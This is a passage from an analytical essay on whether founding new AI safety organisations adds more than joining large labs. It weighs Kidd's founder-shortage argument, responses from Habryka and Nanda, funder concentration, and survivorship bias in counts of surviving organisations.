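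If Anthropic attracts a large share of the best candidates, the next-best candidate for a job there is likely to be nearly as good as the person it hires, so joining makes less difference than the company's importance suggests. A new organisation elsewhere also gives the field some protection if Anthropic is wrong about which risks matter most. In that case, hundreds of its researchers may be working on the wrong problem, and employees with valuable shares may find it hard to notice.

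New organisations are less independent than they look if they depend on the same funders. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and future donors who became rich at Anthropic may prefer work that fits the company's view of the problem. A new organisation provides the most insurance against the prevailing view being wrong when its founder has both a different view and a different funder.

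### Are founders the bottleneck?

Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, argues that the field has enough newcomers but too few people who build organisations for them to work in. Kidd helps to lead MATS and declares this conflict of interest. He also calls his post a set of "hot takes" with less support than he would like.

His main evidence is a set of growth rates from MATS. Each year, applications from would-be mentors were growing by a factor of 2.2, applications from would-be fellows by a factor of 1.8, and the number of working researchers by a factor of only 1.25. He wants the field to be 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At a factor of 1.25 a year, it would become about six times larger. Growing tenfold would take a yearly factor of 1.33, which is not much higher, but growing a hundredfold would take 1.78.

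These figures show that interest is growing faster than jobs. A shortage of founders could explain this, but so could a shortage of money, grantmakers, senior researchers or good ideas. The fast growth in mentor applications is mild evidence against a shortage of mentors, but MATS accepted only 27% of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 programme, down from all of them in summer 2022. No incubator seems to have reported a lack of promising founders, and nobody has collected systematic data on the question.

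Kidd also suggests why founders might be scarce. People who worry about catastrophic risks tend to be cautious and theoretical, which makes them less suited to starting companies, and researchers have more status in the field than founders. This seems plausible, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that founding an organisation already brings high status, at least once the organisation has some momentum.

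Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, made the more basic objection that if the aim is simply to grow the field, people should join large organisations such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb a great many people. He thinks this would often have bad results, but on Kidd's assumptions the results should be good. Kidd answered that a great founder would still grow the field more by starting a research organisation or training programme than by joining a large organisation.

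Habryka supports founding more organisations, but only if the founders understand the problem well. He expects that encouraging young people to start something in "AI safety" will mostly produce companies that sell developers training tasks that make their models more capable. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of the safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka pointed out that selling these tasks had only recently become very profitable, so the count could soon change.

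The count also depends on who qualifies as a safety founder. Habryka asked whether the central examples weren't the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, while Kidd's examples were nonprofits and small companies such as METR, Apollo and Goodfire. An average across safety organisations means little without agreement on whether to include the large companies, because one of them could do more harm by speeding up AI development than all the small organisations do good, or far more good if its safety work succeeds.

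Even a programme that trains other people can have the opposite of its intended effect. A commenter who had helped MIRI recruit researchers from 2018 to 2020 said the clearest effect on any participant was that one person, after their conversations, left another job to make models more capable at OpenAI. Kidd estimates that about 2% of MATS alumni do capabilities work at leading AI developers. That share is reassuringly low, but it doesn't measure the value of the others' safety work.

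Nanda advises gaining experience in the field before founding anything. A junior employee can rely on a mentor's judgement, whereas a founder must constantly decide what matters and may get no clear feedback for years. Most attempts to found interpretability organisations seem doomed to him. Kidd agrees that strong researchers should lead research organisations, but thinks people learn to found organisations mainly by doing it. He also thinks advocacy or training groups may need less research skill. Nanda's advice seems better for someone who hopes to start a new research direction, because success depends so much on choosing the right question.

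### New organisations with old agendas

Hobbhahn thought a new group didn't need a great research agenda, because it could spend its first year repeating other people's experiments or extending their work, and develop its own ideas later. This may be a good way to train researchers, but a group that only copies doesn't make a new research direction start any sooner. In the first example, its value falls to the 7.2 researcher-years from its staff. Founding it is then worth less than joining an existing organisation if more than about 69% of those staff would have done safety work anyway.

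New organisations may usually copy existing ones. Critics of the drive for more organisations complain that incubators, pitches and calls for proposals reward ideas other people already recognise. They would rather see founders take up neglected problems than start another evaluation company. Such problems are hard to find by asking around, since people who had noticed one would probably have mentioned it or started work on it.

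Defenders of new evaluation groups usually argue that three or four good-sized groups are not many for such a large subject, and that new ones can specialise in biology, cyberattacks or manipulation. A second group can also check the first group's results. These are fair reasons to found an organisation, but they support the claim that it would add useful labour, not that its research would be original. Supporters of Redwood Research suspect that its main agenda was fairly counterfactual, though nobody has tested this as thoroughly as Christiano and his critic tested the claims about learning from human feedback.

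Even if the world would be better with many more safety organisations, helping people to start them might not produce that world. If founding any organisation becomes easier, the kinds that were already easiest to start will probably multiply fastest. An incubator that wants new directions has to make unusual organisations in particular easier to start, for example by helping founders explain ideas that sound strange at first.

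The length of the grant also matters. A founder with six months of money has to produce something presentable almost immediately or shut down, which favours extending somebody else's agenda. Two guaranteed years would allow time to explore. A cheaper option is to guarantee people's salaries for two years without guaranteeing that the organisation will last that long, so they can abandon a bad plan without losing their income.

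Funders are selective about new organisations, for good and bad reasons. In 2023 a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said that it wanted to fund new safety organisations but warned readers not to expect fundraising to be easy. Kidd complains that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young groups. Caution makes sense when an organisation could do harm, because a funder cannot write off the damage as an investor writes off a loss. But a rejection is weak evidence against an idea if the funder had no time to study it, or avoids the whole category for legal or political reasons.

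### Organisations that disappear from the record

All these arguments rely on organisations that people remember, and people mostly remember the ones that survived. Kidd lists only successful founders. Nanda struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without a highly experienced founder. Even if every successful organisation had one, an experienced person couldn't estimate their own chance of success without also knowing how many experienced founders failed.

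The table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has the same problem. It gives closing dates for only three of its seventy entries, although the text gives 68 as the number active. Two of the three, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, were long established, and the third was a university research group, so none is a typical failed start-up. Excluding a duplicate, the table lists 33 organisations founded from 2021 to 2023, of which 32 were still active in 2025.

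That is a survival rate of 97%, which is hard to believe. About a fifth of new American businesses close within a year and about half within five. Safety groups may last longer because many have grants or a university behind them, but the more likely explanation is that a web search in 2025 rarely finds a group that closed in 2023. The search also missed some active groups. The table includes only one of six young AI security companies that Kidd names, though some of the others may have started too late to be included.

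Suppose a third of the organisations founded in those years had closed. The 32 survivors would then come from 48 foundings, and 15 of the 16 closures would be missing from the table. If ten of the survivors had started something that other people took up, the success rate would be 31% among the survivors but 21% among all 48. Anyone who estimates the chance of success from a list of existing organisations should reduce the estimate by a similar factor.

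Closures have a limited effect if staff quickly return to what they would otherwise have done, because both their output at the organisation and the displacement then stop. If a third of organisations close this way after one year, the average net contribution of the staff in the first example drops from 7.2 researcher-years to 5.6. Founding is still worth 16 if the 20% chance of success already allows for closures. The loss would be larger if people spent months looking for work or left the field.

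The best correction is to choose the organisations when they start and follow all of them, which incubators make possible. Catalyze Impact reported that some of the eleven organisations in its 2024/25 programme had already received initial funding. The plan for the pilot, Manifund's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, had set a target of at least 30% of the organisations each raising over $1 million within a year.

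A target fixed beforehand is valuable because nobody can adjust it later to suit the organisations that survived. But raising money is not the same as doing useful research, and incubators choose their founders, so the results may not apply to people who start without one. The sample is also small. With eleven organisations, the target means at least four successes, and if the true chance of success were 30% for each, there would be a 96% chance of between one and six successes. Replacing the assumed 20% with a measured figure would take several complete cohorts, including the groups that closed.
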